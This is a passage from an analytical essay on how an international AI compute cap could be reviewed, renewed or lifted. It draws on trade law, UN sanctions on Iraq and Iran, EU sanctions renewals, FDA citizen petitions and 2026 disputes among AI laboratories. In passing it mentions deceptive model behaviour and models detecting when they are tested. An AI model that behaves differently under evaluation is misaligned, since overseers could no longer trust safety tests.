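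With the earlier illustrative figures for the two errors and for a year's delay, the longer interval does better whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.3 percent. This assumes that the longer interval doesn't make the panel's errors more common, which it might, because the evidence would be older.

Negotiators could reduce the harm from a mistaken lapse by letting less of a restriction lapse at once. When an anti-dumping duty lapses, it disappears entirely, but an AI cap that is not justified at review could rise only to the next step, for instance from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Companies would then gain less by preparing for a lapse, and the parties could hold reviews more often with less risk. Negotiators could also set a long term for the cap and allow earlier reviews when someone brings important new evidence. The EU already has interim reviews alongside its five-year expiry reviews,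 although it opened only four interim reviews in 2024, compared with 21 expiry reviews.

A fixed maximum duration would prevent endless renewal. The EU's emergency restrictions on steel imports began in 2018 with a legal limit of eight years, and the EU extended them to that limit, until July 2026. The same rule for an AI cap would be reckless unless the negotiators somehow knew that the danger would be over by the time the cap expired.

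### What the keepers would have to show in year six

In the running example, the panel puts the chance of danger at 30 percent. If the agreement copied anti-dumping law and kept the ban only where danger was "likely", the ban would lapse. Under the 1 percent threshold used earlier, 30 percent would be far more than enough to keep it. The "likely" standard does limited harm in trade. If authorities wrongly end a duty on steel nails, some manufacturers lose sales and may ask for a new duty.

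If the panel's figure of 30 percent mostly reflects what its members believed before the agreement began, those who want to keep the cap could renew it indefinitely without learning anything. Negotiators might therefore demand new evidence at each review. But if they demanded direct proof, the cap could lapse because it had prohibited the experiment needed to provide that proof.

The keepers could still offer indirect evidence. They might show that remedies for deceptive behavior worked well in models trained at 10^22 FLOP, less well at 10^23 and badly at 10^24. They might open the records of larger models that they trained before the cap, or trace a real incident to an ability that grows with scale. Any such evidence has to address the range between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because Japan lost with data that did not address the disputed point. The keepers should also have stated at the previous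 review which results would persuade them to drop the ban. Otherwise they could cite good and bad results alike as reasons for renewal, as Commerce did whether exporters stayed or left.

Those keeping the restrictions would also have to account for how they used the past term, including what research they paid for and whether they allowed any supervised training above the cap. If the estimated chance of danger were 30 percent, they wouldn't need to promise progress, because the danger alone would justify another term. If the estimate fell below 1 percent, they would have to show that further delay was likely to reduce the danger enough to be worth the lost benefits.

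Governments that kept a restriction without doing relevant research would lose their exception under Article 5.7. The same penalty in an AI agreement could expose everyone to a dangerous model because a few governments had neglected their research. It would be safer to take away those governments' right to refuse a supervised test run and make them pay for it. The test would also produce some of the missing evidence.

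The third state might argue instead that a lighter rule would be enough, such as allowing 10^25 runs at inspected sites with no public release. In WTO law, the challenger must show that such an alternative is available, protects equally well and restricts trade significantly less. The United States could not show this in its dispute over fruit. It seems reasonable to ask the same of the third state, as long as the states keeping the restriction must first open their records, which may contain the only data on how well such sites have contained a model of that size.

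## How voting rules change who carries the burden

In a trade dispute, a WTO tribunal decides whether the challenger has shown that a lighter rule would work as well. An AI agreement may have no tribunal, in which case its members vote. Even if the text requires the third state to prove that larger training runs are safe, in practice that state needs votes. It has to convince whichever government can settle the matter, and the default and the voting rule together determine which government that is.

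### Six combinations of default and vote

Suppose nine governments must decide whether to end the ban on training between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. They all accept the review panel's estimate, but they weigh the two errors differently. One would vote to end the ban if the chance that larger runs are safe were at least 50 percent. The others would require 55, 60, 65, 75, 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent. A supermajority is six of the nine.

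The table names the member whose consent is decisive, and the chance of safety at which the ban would end.

| Voting rule | The ban stays unless members vote to lift it | The ban lapses unless members vote to keep it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | The middle member (75%) | The middle member (75%) |
| Supermajority | A fairly cautious member, sixth in line (80%) | A fairly keen member, fourth in line (65%) |
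| Unanimity | The most cautious member (99%) | The member keenest to relax (50%) |

At the panel's estimate of 70 percent, four governments would vote to end the ban and five would vote to keep it. The ban still ends in two of the six cases, because renewing it takes six votes in one and nine in the other.

Under a simple majority, the default outcome matters only if members tie or abstain. It matters more as the required majority grows, just as who bears the burden of proof matters more under a high standard than under "more likely than not". A written standard of proof may have less effect than negotiators hope. If the text requires 80 percent confidence and the panel finds 85, a member that privately wants 99 can still vote no, unless a court can overrule its vote.

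Real bodies often mix these rules. A United Nations Security Council resolution needs nine votes from the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can block it by voting against it. A single permanent member can therefore keep a measure with no expiry date in force, however many other governments are satisfied that it should end.

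### Iraq and the open-ended sanctions

The UN Security Council imposed sweeping trade sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no expiry date. After the war, *Resolution 687 (1991)* tied relief to disarmament. The ban on Iraqi exports would end "upon Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions" on a list. Iraq had fifteen days to declare all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its nuclear material. It then had to give them up under inspection.

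The Council also agreed to review its ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days, but the ban stayed in force if a review ended without agreement. In September 1998 it suspended the reviews because Iraq had stopped cooperating with inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* counts 39 Council resolutions on Iraq and Kuwait between 1992 and 2002, and the main sanctions were still in force after all of them.

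Iraq therefore had to produce evidence that persuaded all five permanent members. Inspectors could destroy the weapons they found, but much of what Iraq had to prove was that they had missed none.

Iraq's own conduct made this much harder. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed many banned weapons and kept poor records, so even a true account was hard to check. Until 1995 it denied having made biological weapons, and it released a large archive only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programs, defected. Other governments that had watched this had good reason to doubt Iraq's next declaration.

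Reasonable doubt of this kind is hard to remove by searching. Suppose a diplomat thought there was an 80 percent chance that Iraq was hiding weapons, and a 70 percent chance that inspectors would find them if they existed. A search that found nothing would lower the diplomat's estimate only to about 55 percent.

But President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, John Major, whose governments both had to be satisfied, said several times that sanctions must stay until Saddam Hussein fell from power, a condition that appeared in no Security Council resolution. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. If Iraqi leaders believed these statements, they had less reason to disarm openly, since no evidence about weapons would have won the American vote.

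Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it. A year later the Security Council tried to offer Iraq a clearer way out of sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999), Iraq would have to cooperate "in all respects" with inspectors for 120 days once a new monitoring system was running. The Council then intended to suspend the main trade bans for 120 days at a time. If the head of either inspection agency reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise.

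A permanent member that distrusted Iraq could have vetoed the first suspension, a later renewal, or a decision to overlook a bad report. Iraq would have had to win the same argument about three times a year to keep sanctions suspended.

The American delegate said that Iraq could expect no benefit of the doubt because of its history of "cheat and retreat." The Chinese delegate asked why Iraq would comply if it saw no prospect of relief, and wanted sanctions to be suspended automatically after a good report from the inspectors, which would have made the inspectors' judgment decisive. Russia complained that vague wording on lifting sanctions, kept in the draft until the last moment, was meant to postpone relief endlessly. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* noted that the Council had left the phrases "cooperated in all respects" and "key remaining disarmament tasks" for later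 discussion, although the prospects for relief depended on both.

China, France and Russia abstained, which let the resolution pass by 11 votes to none. Any of them could have vetoed it, but the old sanctions on Iraq would then have continued with no offer of suspension, which weakened their bargaining position. Iraq rejected the terms and kept inspectors out for almost three more years.

In November 2002, with Iraq under threat of an American invasion, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, gave it a final opportunity to comply and demanded a complete declaration within thirty days. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages and maintained that it had no banned weapons. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, reported that large quantities of weapons and chemical agents were still unaccounted for, but warned the Council not to conclude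 from this that they existed. The United States and Britain treated the gaps as evidence of concealment, while France and Russia wanted more inspections.

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and removed the government that had carried the burden of proof. On 22 May, the Council ended the trade sanctions in Resolution 1483, although it had never agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

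In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. The team found only a small number of old chemical munitions. Iraq had been much closer to compliance on the question the Council had asked than the decisive governments believed. The sanctions may still have kept Saddam Hussein from rebuilding his weapons programs, which the group concluded he wanted to do once sanctions ended. He had also kept some ambiguity about weapons to deter Iran, which makes it harder to blame the Council alone for its mistake.

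The third state in the running case has a different problem from Iraq's, because it must prove something about a future model and may have hidden nothing. But records matter in both cases. A laboratory that deletes its training logs during the cap years could later, like Iraq, be unable to prove a true account of its past.

### The reverse veto

The legal scholar David Caron analyzed this voting problem in 1993, when the Iraq sanctions were less than three years old. He pointed out that once the Security Council has adopted a measure with no end date, a permanent member can veto ending it, just as it could have vetoed adopting it. Caron called this the "reverse veto".

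Caron was concerned about legitimacy. If one member keeps a sanction in place when the other fourteen want to lift it, the sanction still carries the authority of the whole Council. Other governments may come to see it as one country's policy under an international name, and become less willing to obey it or to authorize the next one.

States may also stop obeying restrictions without waiting for a vote. Caron discussed the sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority government had declared independence in 1965. In December 1979, with the rebellion over, Britain wrote to the UN Security Council that it considered the duty to apply sanctions to have ended. Madagascar and the Soviet Union protested. The Council voted to lift the sanctions nine days after Britain's letter, so the dispute did little damage. But if a major AI power declared that a compute cap had served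 its purpose, it could train a large model before anyone settled whether it had the right to.

Amending the UN Charter to remove the reverse veto would require the consent of all five permanent members. Caron therefore looked for remedies that the Council could write into each new resolution, such as a time limit. A permanent member that wants the measure to continue must then win a vote to renew it, which any other permanent member can block. In the table, this moves the decision from the most cautious member to the one most eager to relax the measure.

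Caron's other remedy is a modified voting clause, in which the Council agrees at the start to end the measure by an easier vote than the Charter normally requires. For example, a resolution might let any ten members lift a sanction, with no veto. This gives members with moderate views more influence over the decision and keeps either extreme from controlling it. For a compute cap, this remedy seems the better of the two, because one impatient government could not end the cap alone.

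A permanent member might accept either clause to win the votes it needs for the original measure, but it has little reason to agree once the measure is in force. The Council has since set time limits on several sanctions. In May 2000 it imposed a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which it let lapse after the two countries had made peace.

### Iran: relief that ended unless the Council renewed it

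In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from UN sanctions. The United States and its European partners feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The negotiators solved this by reversing the question the Security Council would vote on.

The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the mechanism, known as "snapback". Any state in the nuclear deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. If the Council did not adopt a resolution continuing the relief within thirty days, the old sanctions returned. A permanent member that wanted sanctions back could therefore veto that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

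France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. The arrangement, including the power to restore sanctions on Iran, was due to end on 18 October, ten years after the deal took effect. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favor (Mishra, 2025), so the abstentions of Guyana and South Korea had the same effect as votes against relief.

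Russia and China tried again a week later, proposing a six-month extension. Pakistan argued that diplomacy needed more time, according to the United Nations, but the vote was again four in favor and nine against, with two abstentions. The sanctions returned that weekend.

If the Council had voted on whether to restore sanctions, the same opinions would have produced the opposite result. Nine votes would have been just enough to pass the resolution, but Russia and China would have vetoed it.

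Snapback also required very little evidence from the states that used it. France cited inspectors' reports that Iran had exceeded all the limits in the deal, and Iran denied breaking it. But the British delegate said the mechanism required only that a participant give notice of what it believed to be a serious breach. Making restrictions this easy to restore protects well against lifting them wrongly, but the restricted state could lose relief over a weak accusation. Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying.

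The parties also disagreed about who could use the mechanism. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but most of the Council refused to recognize the attempt. Russia and China also rejected the European notice in 2025. Finke mentions a similar dispute over whether North Korea has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since the United Nations does not recognize its withdrawal. Even when a clause is written to take effect automatically, other governments still have to accept that it was validly triggered.

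In September 2026, the United States asked the Council to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the restored sanctions. Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the inspectors' governing board had just referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance. Eleven members voted in favor of the extension and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia said that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the Council no longer had a legal basis to discuss the matter.

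The drafters had made the sanctions on Iran return by default but had left their monitoring dependent on an ordinary vote. Iran's relief ended in 2025 after only four votes supported continuing it, while the monitors were lost in 2026 even though eleven votes supported keeping them. An AI agreement that automatically restored a compute cap would also need to restore its inspectors' mandate and budget automatically.

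### The European Union's six-monthly renewals

The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia, which began in 2014, have the opposite default from the Iraq sanctions. They lapse unless all the member states agree to renew them, usually every six months. This puts them in the bottom right cell of the table, where the member that most wants to relax restrictions decides.

The EU renewed its economic sanctions on Russia more than twenty times in a row between 2015 and 2025, even though a single member government could block renewal. A government that threatens to do so may want concessions more than it wants the sanctions to end. In January 2025, Hungary held out until a few days before the deadline, then agreed after the European Commission issued a statement on energy security. In March, the EU removed several people from its separate blacklist to get Hungary's consent to renew it. Neither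 concession concerned whether Russia had met the conditions for relief.

A single government's leverage was greatest over the roughly €210 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen in the EU. If one government had refused to renew the freeze, Russia could have reclaimed the money. On 12 December 2025 the EU changed the legal basis for the freeze to Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers serious economic difficulties. Decisions under Article 122 require a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 percent of member states representing at least 65 percent of the population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the change but could not block it.

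The freeze no longer needs a unanimous vote every six months, so its supporters no longer have to win every government's consent. The other economic sanctions still need that vote. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the change unlawful. Whether or not he was right, his objection would matter to negotiators of an AI agreement. A state may accept a cap only because it can refuse to renew it, and will be warier of signing if it suspects that the others could later find another legal basis and outvote it.

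### An AI agreement run by two leading states

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would control changes to the cap through an Executive Council. Suppose one of them wants a 95 percent chance of safety before it accepts training runs of 10^25 FLOP, and the other wants 80 percent. If the cap stays until both agree to raise it, the third state has to show a 95 percent chance. If the cap lapses unless both agree to renew it, 80 percent is enough. The panel's estimate of 70 percent is too low under either rule, but an estimate of 85 percent would leave the cap in place under the first rule and end it under the second.

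These figures assume that both governments vote on the evidence. A veto-holder that benefits from delay can refuse at any percentage.

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement is more flexible when fewer governments are needed to modify it. This is clearly right for raising a cap. If each government had an independent 70 percent chance of agreeing, two would both agree 49 percent of the time, but five would all agree only 17 percent of the time. Their council can expand to include other powerful states. Expansion would make it look more representative, but if each new member also received a veto, the cap would become harder to raise.

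For the same reason, a seat on the council would be worth less to the third state than it might expect. With a veto, the state could block a lower cap but could not obtain a higher one, because either original member could veto it. The seat would be much more valuable if the cap had an expiry date, since the third state could then refuse to renew it.

The two leading states could instead combine the designs, raising the cap only if both agree but letting either one restore the old cap. Each could accept a first increase more easily, knowing that it could reverse the decision alone. To limit abuse, the agreement could require a state that restores the cap to file specific evidence of danger. However, a model trained above the old cap could still exist after the cap was restored.

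### An AI agreement in which a technical body decides

The Iran resolution also shows how restrictions can be lifted without leaving the decision to a vote of governments. The earlier UN sanctions ended when the Council received a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that Iran had completed a list of actions, such as removing centrifuges. The Council did not vote again, so no permanent member could block the relief once the agency delivered its report in January 2016.

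This worked because the governments had already agreed what Iran must do, and inspectors could count centrifuges. The same resolution asked the agency to report if it ever reached the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use. The agency never reached that conclusion, which would have required ruling out hidden material. A technical body for AI could probably verify that a laboratory had installed the required security or passed a specified test. Asking it whether a model trained with 10^25 operations is safe would be much more like asking for the broader conclusion.

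The third state must persuade the director if one person decides, but if a board of experts votes, the table also applies to votes within the board. Governments that lose their veto over the cap will therefore care a lot about appointments. In 1999 China accused the first inspection commission in Iraq, under its former chairman, of misleading the Council, and the new chairman needed the Council's approval.

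Governments may also want a right to overrule the body, and depending on how that right is worded, it can restore their veto. Suppose the body approves a higher cap. If either leading state can block the approval by objecting, the more cautious one again decides, although it now has to object openly instead of leaving a request unanswered. If both must object to block it, the approval stands whenever they disagree. The Iran resolution used a rule of this second kind for proposed nuclear trade. A joint commission's recommendations took effect unless the Council voted to reject them within five working days, so any permanent member could protect a recommendation by vetoing its rejection.

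## How parties that gain from delay use the evidentiary standard

A government that blocks a higher cap will probably say that the evidence is not good enough yet, and will rarely say that it wants to protect its lead in AI. It may even believe that the evidence is too weak, because a party that loses little from delay has reason to demand more.

### The incumbent's threshold

The 1 percent threshold for danger, B / (B + L), was calculated by setting the harm from a needless restriction (B) at 1 and the harm from a wrongful relaxation (L) at 99. This calculation treated the parties as a group with the same interests.

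Suppose an incumbent loses only 0.2 from a needless restriction, because the cap protects its lead, but would lose the full 99 in a catastrophe. Its threshold is then 0.2 / 99.2, or about 0.2 percent. If the incumbent profits from the restriction overall, B is negative and so is the threshold. No evidence can then satisfy it, because it would rather keep the cap even if everyone knew that development was safe.

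In the earlier example, the third state's system passed a test and the chance of danger fell from 10 percent to 0.6 percent. That meets a 1 percent threshold but not the incumbent's. If the test's errors were independent, a second pass would lower the chance to about 0.03 percent. This would satisfy the incumbent that loses 0.2 from the cap, but the incumbent that profits from it would ask for a third test.

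The incumbent also has more reason to ask for another year of delay. With the earlier figures, a year's delay was worthwhile if it reduced the danger by at least 0.05 percentage points. For an incumbent that loses a fifth as much from each year, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is enough.

No one has to lie to do this. The incumbent can say that a 0.6 percent chance of catastrophe is too high, and many people with nothing to gain would agree. A government that thought wrongly relaxing restrictions was 495 times as bad as needlessly keeping them would have the same 0.2 percent threshold and vote the same way, so outsiders who see only the votes couldn't distinguish it from the incumbent.

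They may learn more from how a government treats its own projects. If it demands 99.8 percent confidence from the third state but accepts 95 percent for a supervised run at one of its own laboratories, caution doesn't explain the difference.

Other governments should also give an interested party's objection less weight. Suppose a request has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe. If a neutral state would object to every unsafe request and two in ten safe ones, its objection should raise the estimate to about 36 percent. If an incumbent would object to every unsafe request and nine in ten safe ones, its objection should raise the estimate only to about 11 percent. An incumbent's support for a higher cap, on the other hand, is much better evidence of safety than an applicant's.

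Applicants have the opposite bias. A developer that would get all the benefit of a larger model but bear only a tenth of the harm would accept a 9 percent chance of danger.

### Who gains and who loses under a cap

| Party | Why it might want to keep the cap | Why it might want to lift it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading state | The cap preserves its lead | Its own laboratories can't advance, and a secret project elsewhere might overtake them |
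| State behind | The leaders can't pull further ahead, and it would share the danger of larger models | It can't overtake the leaders |
| Leading firm | Competitors can't train a better model | It can't sell a better model either |
| New firm | It has time to catch up with models at the cap | It can't win customers with a larger model |

A cap at 10^24 FLOP protects the lead of the United States and China if they are allowed to keep using models already above it. If they must retire those models, other countries can catch up by reaching the cap, and the two leaders have more reason to want it raised.

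China, one of the two leaders in the running case, may still worry about being second. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and concluded that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade. That threat might get China to sign, but China would still have the same reason to want the terms changed at every review.

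States further behind worry that whoever builds superintelligence first may stop everyone else from building it, much as the first nuclear powers used a treaty to discourage others from getting the bomb. A monopoly on superintelligence could go further and restrict every kind of invention. A state that is behind might want to keep the cap because it would share the risks of a larger model but not the benefits, or lift it because it hoped to build one first. Poorer countries therefore may not all side with the third state.

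A company can gain from a rule that adds to its own costs if the rule adds more to its competitors' costs. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this in 1983 as raising rivals' costs. If a safety case costs $20 million to write, that is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion a year, and half for one that takes in $40 million.

The same year another economist, Bruce Yandle, used American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays to explain why such rules can be popular. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could side with the bootleggers and cite the Baptists' reasons for doing so.

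A cap that enriches an incumbent may still be necessary, just as the bootleggers' profits did not prove the Baptists wrong about drinking. Yandle's account is more useful for examining a rule's details, because bootleggers want the law to close legal shops but don't want to be caught themselves. Similarly, a self-interested incumbent would support a strict cap on new models while resisting inspection of its old ones. With AI, one person can also have both roles, such as a chief executive who fears a catastrophe and owns shares in a leading laboratory.

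### Drug makers' petitions against cheaper rivals

Economists can't yet measure strategic delay in AI, but lawyers have measured it in the American drug market. When a drug's patent ends, other companies may sell generic copies if the FDA approves them. The first generic usually costs 5 to 25 percent less than the brand-name drug, and once six or more are on sale, the price falls to about a quarter of the brand's. The brand loses 45 to 90 percent of its market share within a year. Delaying generics by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the brand's maker, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017).

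Anyone may petition the FDA to delay or reject a generic drug, for example because the drug was inadequately tested. The agency has to consider the merits of every petition. In 2007 Congress required it to answer petitions against pending generics within 180 days, later shortened to 150, and allowed it to delay approval only when necessary to protect public health.

Carrier and Minniti's *Citizen Petitions* (2016) examined all the petitions of this type filed from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies made up 108 of the 118 filers. Most of their petitions asked the FDA to require more testing before a generic could go on sale. The FDA granted 9 petitions and denied 100.

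That 92 percent denial rate depends partly on how Carrier and Minniti classified 23 mixed rulings. They counted 17 as denials because the FDA had granted only something minor. In one case, Allergan and another company asked the FDA to require extra studies from anyone copying Restasis, an eye drug. The FDA refused in a 45-page response but agreed to disclose some of its testing methods. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* counts mixed rulings separately. Of the 265 petitions resolved from 2008 to 2023, the agency denied 71 percent, granted 4 percent and gave mixed answers to 22 percent. Petitioners withdrew the rest.

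A high denial rate doesn't prove bad faith, because honest petitions can also fail. The timing of the petitions is more suspicious. For 39 percent of the brand-name drugs involved, somebody filed within six months of the expiration of a patent or other legal protection, and the FDA granted only 2 percent of these late petitions. Bayer filed one on Mirena, a contraceptive device, one day before the device's patent expired. An honest company might also file late, because generics are close to approval then, but it could often have raised a real safety problem earlier.

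Some companies also filed repeatedly. Teva submitted eight petitions to delay generic versions of Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, said in a 2017 complaint that ViroPharma had submitted 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a drug for a dangerous gut infection. The FTC said the filings had no supporting clinical data and had delayed generics, costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Courts dismissed the case because ViroPharma had stopped filing years earlier, without ruling on whether the petitions were abusive.

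It's unclear how much delay petitions cause overall. By 2015 the FDA had reported that six petitions delayed eight generic drugs by 9 to 138 days. But the agency doesn't count a delay if it answers within the deadline, according to Carrier's *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018). It approved six generics on the same day it denied petitions against them, and another 17 in the same month. Those drugs may have been waiting for the answer, or the agency may have held back a denial it had already decided on so that nobody could challenge it in court before the approval. University of California researchers estimated that four baseless petitions cost society $1.9 billion, according to Healthcare Brew's *Citizen petitions can curb generic drug competition, costing billions* (2023).

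Petitioners with a commercial interest are sometimes right. In 2011 two drug companies asked the FDA to limit potentially gene-damaging impurities in the painkiller oxycodone. The agency had been working on the problem since 2002 and agreed to the main request. A rule barring objections from commercial rivals would have excluded their petition. An AI review panel should also expect a mix of sound and unsound objections from laboratories, and it would have fewer experts than those laboratories.

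### Withholding evidence, funding doubt and choosing tests

A generic drug maker has to compare its copy with the original, and some brand-name companies have restricted distribution so that rivals couldn't get samples. Without samples, an applicant can't produce the evidence at all. Since 2019, American law has let generic drug makers sue for them. The leading states could similarly obstruct the third state by withholding the records of their larger models.

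A subtler method is to fund work that casts doubt on the evidence. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies financed research and publicity suggesting that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." Doubt helped the companies fight restrictions because governments wanted proof of harm before acting.

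Doubt helps whichever side wins when the evidence is unclear. If those who want to relax the restrictions must prove that doing so is safe, an incumbent gains by paying for studies that find flaws in safety tests. If those who want to keep the restrictions must prove that the dangers remain, developers who want the cap lifted gain from studies that question those dangers. A panel can't dismiss a result because of its sponsor, since the studies may be sound. Research showing that models can detect when they are being tested, for example, is valuable whoever pays for it. But the panel can ask whether the sponsor also paid for work that might have reduced the doubt, such as a better test.

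Parties that want restrictions relaxed can also mislead a panel without falsifying anything. In the earlier example, 20 percent of unsafe systems passed a weak test, and two passes reduced the chance of danger from 10 percent to 0.5 percent. That calculation assumed that the applicant ran the test only twice. If it ran ten independent versions and submitted the best two results, about 62 percent of unsafe systems would produce two passes, as would nearly all safe ones. The chance of danger would then be about 6.5 percent. The applicant could prevent this misunderstanding by registering every test before running it and reporting every result.

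### The capture charges of 2026

The American dispute over slowing AI concerns domestic law and voluntary agreements, but both sides make arguments that would return at a treaty review.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had already brought accusations of regulatory capture.

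David Sacks replied that the laboratories were free to slow down but should stop asking for something in return. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he objected to suspending antitrust law, which he thought would let the companies "form a cartel", and to an approval process, which he thought would replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do. He also questioned METR's independence.

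Liability avoids one form of capture, since there is no entry test for incumbents to help write. But it applies after the harm has happened, and a company can't pay damages that exceed everything it owns. It suits the harm from a faulty chatbot much better than the losses a cap is meant to prevent.

In his later attack on Amodei's November plan, Sacks argued that it would raise rivals' costs. Large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that build many small custom models would pay them repeatedly. VandeHei and Allen noted the reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them until few safeguards remain.

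The fixed-cost argument is strong against rules that apply to every model but much weaker against a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a business adapting a small model would normally stay far below the cap. The MIRI draft requires no permission below 10^22 FLOP, so most of these businesses would have nothing to file. Developers that wanted to approach the cap would still face the expense, and they are the ones most likely to compete with an incumbent.

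The political scientist David Karpf thought Amodei's concern was genuine but came second to commercial ambition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published in September, Karpf called the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic" and said the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay its stock-market listing. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned.

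Karpf's other criticism was about pay. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If outside evaluators with the same skills sat beside its staff for a fifth of the pay, they would eventually apply to work there. If Anthropic's funders paid them equally well, they would depend on the company they were checking. Karpf compared this to Enron's relationship with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, and pointed out that supervisors inside banks are effective because governments can impose heavy fines.

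There is some evidence that Amodei is sincere. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than support for a limit on every company would be. Six weeks is short, though, and a company with a comfortable lead risks less by waiting than one that is behind.

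In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build it, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold back a dangerous model. He wanted the rules in law because nothing else would ensure that every company complied. This partly answers Karpf, who also wanted government enforcement, though the two disagree more about who should design the rules.

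On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services challenged the slowdown by suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They alleged that the companies' leaders had agreed on 12 September, the day of Amodei's first essay, to slow the pace of competition, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They also cited the July statement by AI employees as an early sign of coordination. The companies did not immediately comment. In his essay, Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the US government to mediate discussions between laboratories, or at least permit them.

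The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint is therefore compatible with a cap that governments impose. The complaint would be more relevant if a treaty let the leading companies agree among themselves on what counts as sufficient evidence of safety.

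Opponents of restrictions can also have a stake, since start-ups and their investors gain if nobody requires expensive tests. These opponents may understate the danger. Sacks said of AI fears, "I think this is becoming a panic," in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. A review panel can learn little from that remark, or from a laboratory head's warning, about what would happen at 10^25 FLOP, so it needs the test results and incident records behind them.

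### What could limit strategic delay

A panel can count a party's silence against it when the party had a duty to produce evidence. How much the silence should change the panel's estimate of danger depends on what else could explain it. Suppose the United States opposes a higher cap and holds records that would settle the question. It would release them 80 percent of the time if they showed danger, and 10 percent of the time if they showed safety. Its silence should then lower a 10 percent chance of danger to about 2.4 percent. If secrecy concerns meant it would release even alarming records only half the time, the estimate should fall only to about 5.8 percent. Neither figure is below 1 percent, so the inference helps the third state but isn't enough for it to win.

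International tribunals have been reluctant to draw adverse inferences when a government withholds evidence. In *Canada – Aircraft*, a 1999 dispute over subsidies for regional jets, Canada refused to give a WTO panel information about the financing of a sale. The Appellate Body confirmed that panels may draw inferences from such a refusal and said it might well have done so itself, but it left the panel's decision not to do so in place. An AI agreement could specify the inference in advance so that panel members wouldn't have to accuse a powerful government on their own initiative.

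Drawing adverse inferences against an applicant is safer than drawing them against an objector. If the third state hides failed tests and the panel assumes the worst, the cap stays and the third state loses some benefits. If the panel raises the cap because the United States hid its records, a mistake could harm everyone. A better penalty for the United States would be to suspend its right to object until it opens the records to inspectors. Meanwhile, the panel would judge the danger on the rest of the evidence.

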